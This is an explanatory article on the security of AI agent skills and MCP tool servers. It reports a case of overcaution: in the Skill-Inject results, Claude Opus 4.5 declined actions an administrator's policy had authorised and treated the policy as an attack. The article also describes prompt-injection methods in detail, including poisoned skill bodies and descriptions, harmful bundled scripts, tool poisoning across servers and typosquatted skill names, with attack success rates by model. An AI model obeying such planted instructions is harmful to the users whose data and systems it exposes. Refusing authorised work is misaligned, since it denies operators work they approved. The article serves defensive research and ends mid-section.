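# Security of skills and tool servers for AI agents when nobody can prove who wrote them

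## What skills and tool servers are and how an agent loads them

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, reading files and calling tools. A surrounding program executes each step the model outputs and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. All the information the model is given at any moment is in one stretch of text called the context window, such as the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of a file it has just opened. The program adds the standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user types anything.

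An extension is a third-party package whose text enters that context and changes what the agent does. A skill is an extension in the form of a folder built around an instruction file named SKILL.md, which the agent reads when a task seems to call for it. A tool server is a program that provides the agent with operations, such as searching a mailbox or querying a database, and describes them in text the model reads. People install both from public catalogues, much as they would a phone app. They have no good way to establish who wrote most of these packages, whether the contents will change, or whether the packages do what their descriptions say.

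### From reviewed plugins to open folders

OpenAI opened the first large market for such extensions in March 2023, with plugins for ChatGPT. A plugin developer published a short manifest and a machine-readable description of a web service. The description listed each operation with its parameters and their types, and ChatGPT called the service over the internet. The code ran on the developer's servers, not on the user's computer. The manifest also included prose addressed to the model, so steering a model through a description dates back to plugins. But that prose came with a typed interface, and OpenAI reviewed each plugin before listing it in its store. OpenAI retired plugins in the spring of 2024.

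Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. MCP is an open standard for the messages that pass between an agent application and a tool server. Anyone can write a server, and any compatible application can connect to it without approval from a central store. MCP kept the typed parameters of the plugin era but not the compulsory review. Many MCP servers run as ordinary programs on the user's machine, with the same access to files as the user. By January 2026, Anthropic was describing MCP as the standard way to connect agents to outside systems, but said that agents still lacked expertise in particular kinds of work (*Building agents with Skills*, 2026).

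Anthropic introduced skills on 16 October 2025 in an engineering post, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, and published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. The post compares writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new employee. The comparison is fair, since most skills contain a procedure, some warnings and perhaps a script or two. The software developer Simon Willison read the standard the day after its release and called it "deliciously tiny" but also heavily under-specified (Willison, 2025). He pointed to a metadata field that can hold anything and an allowed-tools field whose effect may vary between agents.

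The Agent Skills specification is small, which makes it easy to adopt. In April 2026 the official list of compatible products, Agent Skills' *Client Showcase*, had 33 entries, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Snowflake's Cortex Code. These products come from competing companies and run on different models, but the same skill can work in all of them. Skills and MCP servers have since begun to merge into one package. Agent Plugins' *Compatible Clients* documents a format that can contain both, and VS Code and Cursor are among the programs that load it.

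### What is in a skill folder

The Agent Skills *Specification* requires one file, SKILL.md, and permits any others. By convention, authors put executable code in a subfolder called scripts, further documentation in references, and templates, images or data in assets. SKILL.md opens with labelled fields called frontmatter. These must include a name of at most 64 characters, identical to the name of the skill's folder, and a description of at most 1,024 characters, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The author may add a licence, a compatibility note (for example, that the skill needs internet access), a list of pre-approved tools and a free-form metadata map. The body follows the frontmatter and contains the instructions, written in ordinary prose with light formatting. The format places no restrictions on the body.

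An author can record a name and a version number in the metadata map. The specification's sample gives "example-org" as the author and "1.0" as the version. Both are strings that anyone can type, and the format has no dedicated field for a publisher's key, a signature or a fingerprint of the files. The project supplies a validation program, but it checks only whether the frontmatter is well formed and follows the naming rules, so a folder can pass with any author's name on it.

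### A PDF skill from startup to finished form

Anthropic's post uses the example of a skill behind Claude's document editing. Claude could already understand PDFs well enough but had trouble manipulating them, for instance filling in a form. The skill's folder contains SKILL.md, two more text files (reference.md and forms.md), and a Python script that extracts the fields from a PDF form.

Suppose a user has installed this skill along with a few dozen others. When the agent starts, the program copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt and leaves the rest on disk. Agent Skills calls this stage discovery. It takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a model takes in text), so fifty skills take about 5,000 tokens, roughly the recommended maximum for the full instructions of a single skill. Skills are loaded in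 stages only to save tokens. A side effect is that the description, which is free text by the skill's author, sits next to the operator's own instructions in the system prompt in every session, including the many in which the agent never uses the skill.

When the user asks for help with a PDF form, the model compares the request with the skill descriptions loaded at startup. If it chooses the PDF skill, it runs a shell command that reads SKILL.md and brings the entire body into the context. This step is called activation. The specification recommends keeping the body under 500 lines and 5,000 tokens because the agent reads all of it at once. A skill's author writes both the instructions and the short text the model uses to decide whether to read them. For this reason, Anthropic advises authors to pay special attention to the name and description, and the specification suggests including specific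 keywords that help an agent recognise a relevant task. A dishonest author can follow the same advice to make the model more likely to activate a skill.

In the last stage, execution, the agent follows the instructions and opens further files as it needs them. SKILL.md refers to forms.md for form-filling, so Claude reads that file too, but reference.md stays on disk unless it is needed. Because unread files take up no context, Anthropic considers the amount of material a skill can hold "effectively unbounded". This also makes a skill harder to review before installation, because the file that matters may be one that the agent opens only in rare circumstances, several steps from the page the reviewer read first.

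Then Claude runs the Python script on the user's document. The computer executes the code and the model gets back what the script prints, here a list of form fields, so neither the script nor the PDF has to enter the context. Code gives the same answer every time, and it is faster, cheaper and more reliable than a model that sorts a list or parses a file token by token. But the model may never see the source of a program it has just run, and the printed output need not show whether the script also read an unrelated file or opened a network connection. Claude could read the script first, but the loading sequence doesn't require it. Anthropic asks authors to make clear whether a given script is there to run or to read.

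Bundled scripts run with the agent's own privileges, as *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) points out, and so does any command the agent issues when following the skill's written instructions. The paper distinguishes two channels through which a malicious skill can do harm. The code channel is the scripts, and the instruction channel is the text that the agent reads and follows. A skill can do harm through the instruction channel even if its folder contains no executable files.

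Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly, paying particular attention to code dependencies, bundled resources and instructions to connect to outside networks. This advice is sound, but it relies on users being able to tell which sources deserve trust, and on the skill's folder staying the same after the audit.

Standing instruction files usually hold a project's conventions, such as how to run its tests. Many coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md in the project they are working on, while Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md and Cursor has used .cursorrules. The agent loads the file at the start of a session, without a discovery stage or a judgement of whether it is relevant. Developers don't install these files as extensions, and may receive one along with the code when they copy someone else's project.

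### How a tool server presents its tools

A tool server exchanges messages with a client, the component of the agent application that implements the protocol, rather than providing a folder. The client first sends a tools/list request, and the server returns a definition of each tool it offers. Under the November 2025 version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), a definition contains a unique name, a description, and an input schema, which formally specifies the tool's parameters and their types, and may also contain a display title and icons. The sample in the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), is a tool called get_weather, described as getting current weather information.

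The description matters most as input to the model, although the specification labels it "human-readable" and a person may well see it on an approval screen. The client includes the tool definitions in the model's context, and the model uses them to choose a tool that suits the request and fill in its parameters. For a question about the weather in Oslo, it selects get_weather and supplies the city. The client then sends a tools/call request, the server runs its own code and returns a result, and the client passes the result to the model, which uses it to write an answer.

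Text from the server reaches the model through tool descriptions before any call and through results afterwards. The schema constrains what the model sends to the server. For example, it can require a location to be a string, and software can check that it is. The schema can't be used to check whether the description is honest or what the server does with the location once it has it. When a client puts a server's whole tool list into the context, that includes the descriptions of tools the model never calls, just as the context includes the descriptions of unused skills.

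A server can change its tools and notify the client, which then requests the list again and receives the new definitions. Under the official specification, Model Context Protocol, the list may also depend on the authorisation sent with a request, so two users with different permissions can see different tools, but it may not otherwise vary between connections. Users can read a skill's files on their own disk, but when a server runs on someone else's computer, they can see only the tool descriptions and results and have to trust the code.

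### Registries and their size

A registry is a public catalogue from which people find and install extensions. One example is ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in the first half of 2026. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, each listing has an owner, one or more published versions, the files, a changelog, counts of downloads, installs and stars, and a security scan status. Publishing a new version creates a record that nobody can alter. Anyone can publish on ClawHub, subject to automated checks, user reports and action by moderators.

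Other registries store fewer skills themselves and index more that are hosted elsewhere. The web hosting company Vercel launched skills.sh together with a command-line installer, and at launch it named 17 agents on which people had already used the installer to add skills. Vercel's *About skills.sh* describes a directory of every public skill distributed through the installer, ranked by anonymous install counts from users who opted in. Partner firms audit the listed skills, and Vercel removes those that fail every partner's audit, so a skill that fails only some audits can stay listed. SkillsMP indexes public skill files from across GitHub, the code-hosting site, so an author's skill can appear there without the author having submitted it.

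Their sizes differ accordingly. SkillsMP listed 1,640,440 skills on 6 June 2026, according to *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026), a study of how skills depend on one another. The researchers were able to download 1,434,046 of them, about 87.4%. The rest had dead links, had gone private or were otherwise unavailable. ClawHub is far smaller but has grown quickly. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the number of visible listings nearly doubled in 91 days and that most of those visible in June dated from just two months. It counted 61,990 skills that all three of the registry's security scanners had covered, so the full catalogue held at least that many. Vercel's page gives no total for skills.sh.

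These numbers shouldn't be added together, because the same skill can appear in several catalogues. A listing also doesn't mean that anyone has looked at the skill. Xiong and Zhang report that 77.86% of ClawHub skills had no stars and no comments.

### Hashes, signatures and prompt injection

A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. The most common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a value of 64 characters, and changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different value. According to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), the ClawHub registry checks for malware by computing a SHA-256 hash for every skill and looking for a match in the database of VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google. If there is no match, it uploads the whole skill for analysis. Comparing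 hashes shows whether two files are the same, but not how similar two different files are. In the SkillsMP collection, only 0.52% of records, or roughly 7,500 skills, shared a hash with another record, but that count leaves out copies with even one character changed.

A digital signature links a file to the holder of a particular key, which a hash alone can't do. The signer uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a value from the file. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. For example, an Android phone ordinarily accepts an app update only if the signature traces back to the key used to sign the installed version. Checking a signature doesn't establish who holds the key or whether that person is trustworthy.

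Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions in place of its user's or operator's. It works through the meaning of the text, which hashes and signatures don't check. In direct injection, the attacker talks to the model, as when a customer types a message that gets a shop's support chatbot to ignore the shop's rules. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text where the model will read it while working for somebody else. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a web page, and a line hidden in the page might lead the agent to send the user's private files to a stranger.

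Hostile text in a skill or a tool description most resembles indirect prompt injection, since it comes from a third party and reaches the model during the user's work. The fit is imperfect because a user installs a skill so that the agent will follow its author's instructions, whereas an agent summarising a web page has no reason to follow instructions on the page.

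## Why an agent cannot reliably tell a hostile instruction from a legitimate one

### The boundary that databases have and language models lack

Databases offer a clear example of a boundary between instructions and data. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by surname using SQL, the standard language for database commands. If the programmer builds each command by pasting whatever the visitor types into a string, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, and the database will run it as part of the command. Parameterised queries prevent this attack, which is called SQL injection. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database parses it and fixes its structure. The program sends the surname separately, and the database compares it with the stored surnames without parsing it as SQL.

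A system has an instruction–data boundary if it decides which parts of its input can determine its actions before it reads the rest, and nothing in the rest can change that decision. This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. For example, a parameterised database query treats a surname that contains SQL commands as text, like any other surname, so an attacker can't get the commands to run by rewording them.

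A language model has no separate step for distinguishing instructions from data, because everything in its context reaches it as one sequence of tokens. Chat formats include markers that show where each source begins, and training teaches the model to give the system prompt and the user more weight than a retrieved document. But the markers are tokens too, and the model computes its output from the whole sequence. Whether it obeys an instruction in a document therefore depends on the wording, the position and the surrounding text. Training can make obedience unlikely, but it can't rule it out as a database can by keeping commands separate from data.

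In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) graded three generations of extensions on this boundary. They gave ChatGPT plugins the best of four grades because of their typed interface, rated MCP as partially exposed, and gave skills the worst grade, which is for designs that amplify the exposure. The order seems right, but the grade for plugins looks generous because their manifests contained prose and their servers returned text to the model. A typed interface doesn't limit how such text affects what the model does next.

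### Why a skill is harder than a web page

For web pages, developers can aim for the simple rule that an agent ignores instructions found in data. Several defences build on this rule. Spotlighting, for example, wraps outside text in delimiters or an encoding so that the model can recognise it, and some detectors look for commands in text that shouldn't contain any.

Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILL-INJECT* that these defences don't carry over to skills. A skill file consists of instructions, and the skill is useless if the agent ignores them. A detector that flags files containing instructions would therefore flag every skill, hostile or legitimate. Parameterised queries protect a database from hostile data, but a skill's author writes the equivalent of the query itself, so they offer no protection here.

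Stricter designs have the same problem. Some derive the agent's plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. Retrieved text can then fill in values but not add steps, much like the input to a parameterised query. This works when the request determines the plan, as with "send Anna the notes from Monday's meeting". But people install skills to supply steps they haven't spelled out, and the agent learns those steps only when it opens the file.

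Skills also describe systems and company procedures that the model has no information about, so it can't easily tell whether an odd step is normal practice there or an attack. An instruction to share a summary through a team's collaboration tool is harmless when the agent is editing internal documentation but leaks secrets when the agent is working with passwords. Attackers also have less need to hide an instruction in a skill than in an email, because people read their emails but rarely audit a whole skill.

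### Where the hostile text can sit

Hostile text in a skill's body reaches the model after activation, when the agent has already judged the skill relevant and begun to follow it. The text appears among useful instructions and in the same format. Schmotz and colleagues found that its position in the file affected the attack's success far more than the user's task did. The body can also direct the agent to a bundled script. Moving the harmful action into a script raised the attack's success rate from 53.8% to 71.8% for instructions whose harm depends on context, and from 53.7% to 62.8% for plainly harmful ones. In many of these runs, the model executed the script without reading it.

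A hostile description acts from startup, before the agent has opened any skill. When the same team added one sentence to the description of an already poisoned skill, the attack's average success rate across three models rose from 38.7% to 52.8%, according to the paper's table, although its text gives a smaller gain of 10.6 points. A warning that prohibited the harmful action had cut the success rate from 46.8% to 26.1%, but the added sentence brought it back up to 43.7%.

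Tool poisoning is the equivalent attack through a tool server. The attacker puts instructions in an MCP tool's description, where they can influence the model even if it never calls the tool. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer described this attack in a 2025 security notice. The user may see only a short label and a request for approval, while the model receives the full description.

An honest extension can also fetch hostile content. An email skill may open a message from a stranger, and a search server may return a page that an attacker controls. This is ordinary indirect prompt injection, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied in a large public competition and traced to agents' handling of emails, documents and code repositories. Inspecting the extension can't reveal the hostile text, because it is in the fetched content. But the rule about ignoring instructions in data fully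 applies here, so model training has the best prospects in this case.

### Interference between extensions in one context

An agent's context does not separate extensions from one another the way a phone's operating system separates the memory of its apps. If a user connects five tool servers and installs thirty skills, all their descriptions sit in one sequence, and nothing prevents a sentence in one extension's description from affecting how the agent uses the others.

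Beurer-Kellner and Fischer showed that a malicious server's tool description can change how the model uses a trusted server's tools, so the harmful call goes through a program that the user has good reason to trust. The trusted server receives a well-formed request and has no sign that anything is wrong. A log of the agent's actions would record a call to the trusted server.

Skills that each appear benign can also cause harm only when they run together. SnipVote's *Skill cascading attacks evade agent scanners across 213 test cases* (2026), a machine-written digest of research, describes a paper on malicious behaviour divided among several skills in this way. The tests covered OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex. The digest gives no success rate, so it is evidence that such combinations exist but little indication of how often they would work.

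Skills can interfere with each other even when none of them is malicious. One may require a backup of every document while another requires confidential files to stay on the machine. The model has to reconcile the two, and neither author could have foreseen the conflict.

### What Skill-Inject measured

Schmotz and colleagues built Skill-Inject to test how often agents obey hostile instructions in skill files. It has 202 injection–task pairs, each of which combines a poisoned skill with a job that calls for it. The 23 skills cover work such as document editing, machine learning, payments and healthcare. Seventy-six pairs use "obvious" injections, such as ransomware or the deletion of a user's files, which an agent should refuse under any circumstances. The other 126 use "contextual" injections that could be legitimate in some organisations, for example an instruction to back up edited presentations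 to an outside server.

The agent ran each task in an isolated container that recorded its shell commands. A separate language model then judged the agent's final answer, the files it left and the command history, scoring harm and usefulness separately. An attack counted as successful if the judge found evidence that the agent had carried out the injected action, and the user's task counted as successful if the output met the request. If an attack would make the user's task impossible, for instance by deleting files the task needed, the researchers left that combination of attack and task out of the usefulness score.

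They tested 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each in its own company's coding agent. For the contextual injections, they also varied the organisation's policy. Under a warning policy, the agent's standing instructions ruled out the type of action the skill requested. Under an authorising policy, the instructions approved it, so the correct behaviour was to comply. The table shows how often eight of the models carried out the injected action.

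| Model | Obvious, one run | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, warned | Contextual, authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |
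| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |

The results for obvious injections are the most alarming, because no policy or local custom could excuse following them, and Sonnet 4.5 carried out nearly half. The contextual results without a policy are harder to interpret, because an agent that follows a plausible backup procedure may be doing what its user wants. Schmotz and colleagues call this case ambiguous. The warned column is a fairer test. A warning helped GPT-5.2 a great deal but Gemini 3 Pro hardly at all.

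Safer models were not always less useful. Without a policy, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 both completed 96.1% of users' tasks while resisting most attacks. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest attack rate in the table but completed only 64.8%, so part of its apparent safety may come from failing to follow the skill at all. The researchers give a similar explanation for GPT-4, whose context window was too short for many of the skill files.

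*Skill-Inject* reports an attack success rate of up to 80%, but its figures for that maximum are inconsistent. The text gives 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash on contextual injections without a policy, while the detailed table gives 67.6%. On obvious injections, when the attacker got several attempts with different skills, positions and tasks, the attack success rate was 83.3% for the same model and 16.7% for Opus 4.5. *SkillSecurer* (2026) summarises Skill-Inject's results as 7–17% for Opus 4.5 and 57–83% for Google's Gemini models. Those ranges run from the rate for contextual injections with a warning to the rate for repeated attempts. The Gemini range fits only Gemini 3 Flash; the equivalent range for Gemini 3 Pro is 42–50%.

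These attacks were all fairly simple, and Schmotz and colleagues expected a determined attacker to do better. *SkillSecurer* describes a later method, POISE, that revises its attack after observing how the agent responds. On 25 of Skill-Inject's tasks, POISE succeeded 89% of the time against GPT-5.2 in Codex, while the same model had carried out 18.3% of the obvious injections. The two tests used different sets of attacks, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but a low score against fixed attacks gives limited reassurance.

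### Results for models released later in 2026

Developers have reported large improvements since then, mostly for hostile content that an agent fetches. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a benchmark of 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with fifteen. With fifteen attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 20.0% of the time. Anthropic also ran an adaptive attacker in coding environments, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. When Opus 5 reasoned before acting, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one worked in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Adding a safeguard that inspects tool results cut this to four scenarios.

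In the best-known result from the card, no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported this result and noted OpenAI's admission in December that the problem may never be fully solved. The model was tested with two additional safeguards, one that checks incoming text and another that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, 3.7% of attempts succeeded.

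OpenAI also reports low failure rates. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly in chat. For attacks hidden in content that agents process, the average failure rates were 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for Luna, another version of GPT-5.6. Luna did slightly better than Sol on these hidden attacks but much worse in Anthropic's tests, where an attacker allowed fifteen attempts succeeded 43.9% of the time. Such rates depend heavily on who chose the attacks and how many attempts they allowed.

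The security vendor PromptArmor reports higher rates in *FrontierBreach*, which simulates office work. Attacks succeeded in 4.3% of cases against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Opus 5 and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and designed the test to be hard on the newest models, but neither fact explains such a wide spread between models.

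None of these figures measures how a model treats a poisoned skill. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) found that the same model weights that resisted all 140 handwritten injections in a browser could fail when the hostile text was in a skill file for a coding agent. The coding tests used scripted shell output instead of a real computer, so the rates may not carry over to everyday use. Still, the contrast fits the earlier argument that a model that has learned to resist hostile instructions in web pages won't necessarily resist them in skills.

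*One Skill, Two Masters* (Hao, Min and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a newer run of Skill-Inject. It applies its own attack, which works through bundled code, to 44 tasks and 17 skills from that benchmark. The researchers placed test files and mock services in the agent's environment and checked them afterwards for the specified harmful effect. This effect occurred within two runs in 71.0% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 77.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 85.8% for GPT-6 Luna and 96.0% for DeepSeek Pro. In most of the successful attacks the agent also completed the user's task, so the user would have received a good document or a working program with no sign of the attack.

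These numbers aren't comparable with Skill-Inject's original ones, because the attack is stronger and gets two chances. They also come largely from smaller, cheaper models such as Haiku and Flash. Hao and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was much more cautious in Claude Code, where it inspected added code and rejected actions unrelated to the task. Their attack still caused harm more often than two older methods did.

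The 80% figure is not a fair estimate for simple attacks on the best models, and probably never was, given how Opus 4.5 performed. It is still realistic for a well-made skill attack on some widely used models released in late 2026.

### The argument that filtering and scaling are not enough

Schmotz and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor input filters will solve the problem by themselves. Their argument can be set out in steps:

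1. A skill consists of instructions, so the presence of an instruction is no evidence of an attack.
2. Some instructions are legitimate in one setting and harmful in another.
3. The facts that distinguish the settings often lie outside the skill, such as who runs a server or whether an employer has approved it.
4. A filter that sees only the skill must give the same verdict in both settings, so it will be wrong in one of them.
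5. A more capable model makes better use of the facts it has, but it can't use facts that nobody has given it.
6. Therefore filtering and scaling need help from a source of authorisation outside the skill.

The step about filters is hard to dispute, because no filter can tell two identical files apart. But it applies only to instructions that are harmful in some contexts and legitimate in others. An instruction to encrypt a user's files and send the password to a stranger is harmful everywhere, so a filter or a well-trained model could in principle catch every instance. The argument therefore doesn't explain the 68.3% success rate for obvious injections against GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. That result is a failure of training, which later models could fix.

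The part of the argument about model capability is weaker. An agent has much more information than a filter, including the user's request and the files it has open. It can notice that a "summary" contains passwords. It can also ask whether the user recognises a server, though this interrupts the user. A better model should be better at deciding when to ask. The benchmark does show that size alone isn't a good guide to resistance, since Haiku 4.5 resisted more attacks than the larger Opus 4.5. Developers' recent gains also owe a lot to training aimed at this weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, describes training an automated attacker to find failures that OpenAI could then correct.

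Opus 4.5 carried out only 1.4% of the approved actions under the authorising policy, compared with 26.6% with no policy at all. In some transcripts it dismissed the administrator's policy as part of the attack. That suspicion was reasonable, because an attacker might also claim that the company had approved a server. Adding a statement of approval to the context doesn't solve the problem, because the model can't reliably tell whether the statement came from someone with the authority to make it.

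Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, says that prompt injection cannot be prevented in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader replied that nobody has proved prevention impossible, and that a future architecture might not process everything as one undifferentiated stream. The reader is right that the known weakness belongs to current designs. But even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have to receive a skill as instructions, so a new architecture would help less against hostile skills than one might hope.

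### What ranking the sources of instructions can do

The main alternative to filtering is to train models to treat instructions differently according to their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the best-known version. It ranks the system prompt highest, then the user, then third-party content such as tool results. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 to follow lower-ranked instructions that agreed with higher-ranked ones, and to act as if conflicting ones weren't there. They also trained it to ignore all instructions inside tool results. The resulting model was considerably more robust, including against types of attack that its training hadn't covered.

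StruQ, which Sizhe Chen, Julien Piet and colleagues published in 2024, stays closer to the database model. An application sends its prompt and its data to the model in separate slots. A program in front of the model marks the slots with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so that nobody can forge a slot. The developers fine-tune the model to answer only the prompt, using examples with instructions planted in the data slot. In the paper's tests, StruQ stopped nearly all handwritten attacks. It did less well against attacks that an algorithm had optimised for the model, as one would expect, because the model has only learned from examples to ignore instructions in the data slot.

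The case for this approach is strong when a legitimate extension fetches hostile content. It needs no list of known attacks, and the low attack success rates in recent system cards show that training can be effective. A hierarchy can also help with skills when a higher-ranked source provides relevant guidance. Skill-Inject's warning policy, for example, cut GPT-5.2's attack success rate on contextual injections from 30.2% to 6.5%.

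A skill is hard to place in the ranking. The agent opens SKILL.md with a shell command, so the text arrives as a tool result. A model that ignored all instructions in tool results would ignore the whole skill, including its legitimate instructions. If the developer raises the skill's rank so that the model follows it, any hostile instructions gain the same rank, because the whole file has one source. StruQ has the same problem, because the model ignores instructions in a skill placed in the data slot but follows all of them if the skill is placed in the prompt slot.

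Ranking skill instructions below the user but above ordinary data seems the most reasonable compromise, and it settles open conflicts in the user's favour. But a hierarchy helps only when instructions conflict. Most users never mention backups or outside servers, so a well-written malicious instruction about them may contradict nothing the user has said. Skill descriptions are a greater problem because they sit in the system prompt, which the hierarchy treats as most trustworthy. Schmotz and colleagues therefore recommend treating skill files as untrusted by default, giving each skill as few privileges as it needs, and requiring separate authorisation for actions that affect the outside world.

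## What cryptographic identity proves and what it leaves open

### Four questions about an extension

A model can't reliably recognise a hostile instruction from the text alone, so users need other evidence. There are four separate questions to ask about an extension, and a good answer to one doesn't settle the others. Many people would start by asking who wrote it.

Suppose a skill for filling in tax forms names a large accounting firm as its author. Publisher identity concerns whether the firm really released it. A digital signature can confirm this if the user knows which public key belongs to the firm. Integrity means that the agent loads the same bytes somebody approved. A content hash recorded at approval is enough to check this, even if nobody knows the author. Provenance is a checkable record of where the skill came from, such as the repository and revision, who packaged it and which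 registry distributed it. Behavioural trust is confidence that the skill will fill in tax forms and do nothing else. It rests on evidence of what the skill does, such as a careful reading or a trial run.

A signature also gives some protection to integrity, but the firm can sign a new version tomorrow with an equally valid signature. A user who reviewed the old version needs its hash to detect the change.

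Knowing who published a skill does not show that it is safe, especially when the publisher is the attacker. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) notes that program analysis traditionally assumes a trustworthy developer, whereas the author of a malicious skill may have intended the harm. In that case, verifying the publisher correctly identifies the attacker, which helps an investigator but does not protect a user who has never heard of them.

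Users can check less about a tool server that runs on someone else's computer. An HTTPS certificate shows that the client has reached the domain in the address, which is a form of publisher identity. But users never receive the server's code, so they can compare only the tool descriptions with an approved hash.

### What a typical skill answers today

For a typical skill, none of the four questions has a firm answer. The author's name is self-declared, and the format requires no signature. Anyone can call a skill "verified" or "official", as *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* points out, and each marketplace decides whether to police such claims.

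These labels can influence models as well as people. *Skills registry threat models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which four models chose between ordinary skills and adversarial variants that did the same job. On average, they picked the adversarial variant 77.6% of the time. Phrases such as "officially verified" were among the features of a description that made the models more likely to choose a skill.

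Names are easy to imitate. Most skill registries take their names from GitHub, so a skill's name is the path to its repository and is only as secure as the account that owns it. Registries with their own names mostly give them to whoever claims them first, without reserving any for official publishers or checking for near-duplicates. According to *Trust Without Verification* (2026), publishing a skill requires only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account. It cites a skill called polymarket-traiding-bot, which relies on people missing the misspelling. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes skills named clawhub and clawdhub1, after the registry.

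Integrity protection could be much better with little extra work. As of June 2026, a skill's "version" usually meant whatever the repository's main branch contained when the agent fetched it, according to *Skills registry threat models*. Installers that kept a record of what they had installed typically recorded the name and version but no hash. Some registries already computed a hash for every file at publication but never sent it to the user's machine.

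Skills have one provenance advantage over conventional software packages. A package in a registry may differ from its supposed source code, whereas a skill is usually the repository folder itself, so a user can often see which account hosts it. The user cannot see whether anyone vouches for that particular revision. *Skills registry threat models* found signed provenance records mostly missing for skills, including at registries that offered them for plugins.

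Developers are starting to gather evidence about how skills behave, which they can do without knowing who wrote them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that OpenClaw is working with NVIDIA to document what each skill does and to run an analysis tool on all of them.

### The "unsigned binary" argument

The best-known argument for signing skills appeared on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. On 30 January, an account called eudaemon_0 posted "The supply chain attack nobody is talking about: skill.md is an unsigned binary". *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the post with cuts. eudaemon_0 wrote that someone called Rufio had scanned all 286 skills on ClawdHub (later renamed ClawHub) using YARA rules, which search files for known patterns, and had found one, presented as a weather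 tool, that was stealing the secret keys agents use to log in to other services.

The AI Times' *Credential Stealer Found Hidden in ClawdHub Skill Library* (2026) gives a fuller account of the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Skills are unsigned, so anyone can publish anything.
2. An installed skill runs with all the agent's permissions.
3. No record shows which data a skill reads or sends.
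4. There is no reputation system, so a trusted author's skill looks the same as an attacker's.
5. Most agents install skills without reading them, because their training makes them helpful and trusting.
6. Moltbook had 1,261 registered agents, so a popular-looking skill that 10% of them installed would compromise 126.
7. Agents therefore need better protection against malicious skills.

The post proposed four measures. Authors would sign their skills, with their identities verified through Moltbook. Each skill would have an "isnad chain" listing who wrote it, who audited it and who vouches for it. A permission manifest would list what the skill needs to access. Agents would scan skills and publish the results for one another.

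The post was certainly prominent. *Moltbook Weekly*, a column written by an AI agent, reported 4,016 upvotes by about 10 February (BornAgainBeardy, 2026). Live in the Future's *335 Poisoned Skills, 300,000 Exposed Agents* later reported 7,909 and called the post the site's highest-scoring thread. These figures don't measure readership. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* describes another account that collected 316,416 upvotes, probably because its human user had found a way to inflate the total.

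Authorship is much harder to establish. The account's human user had built a messaging app that the account promoted, and Astral Codex Ten suspected that a human sometimes controlled the account directly. A second report, The AI Times' *Credential Stealer Found Hiding in ClawdHub Weather Skill* (2026), credits parts of the argument to Rufio.

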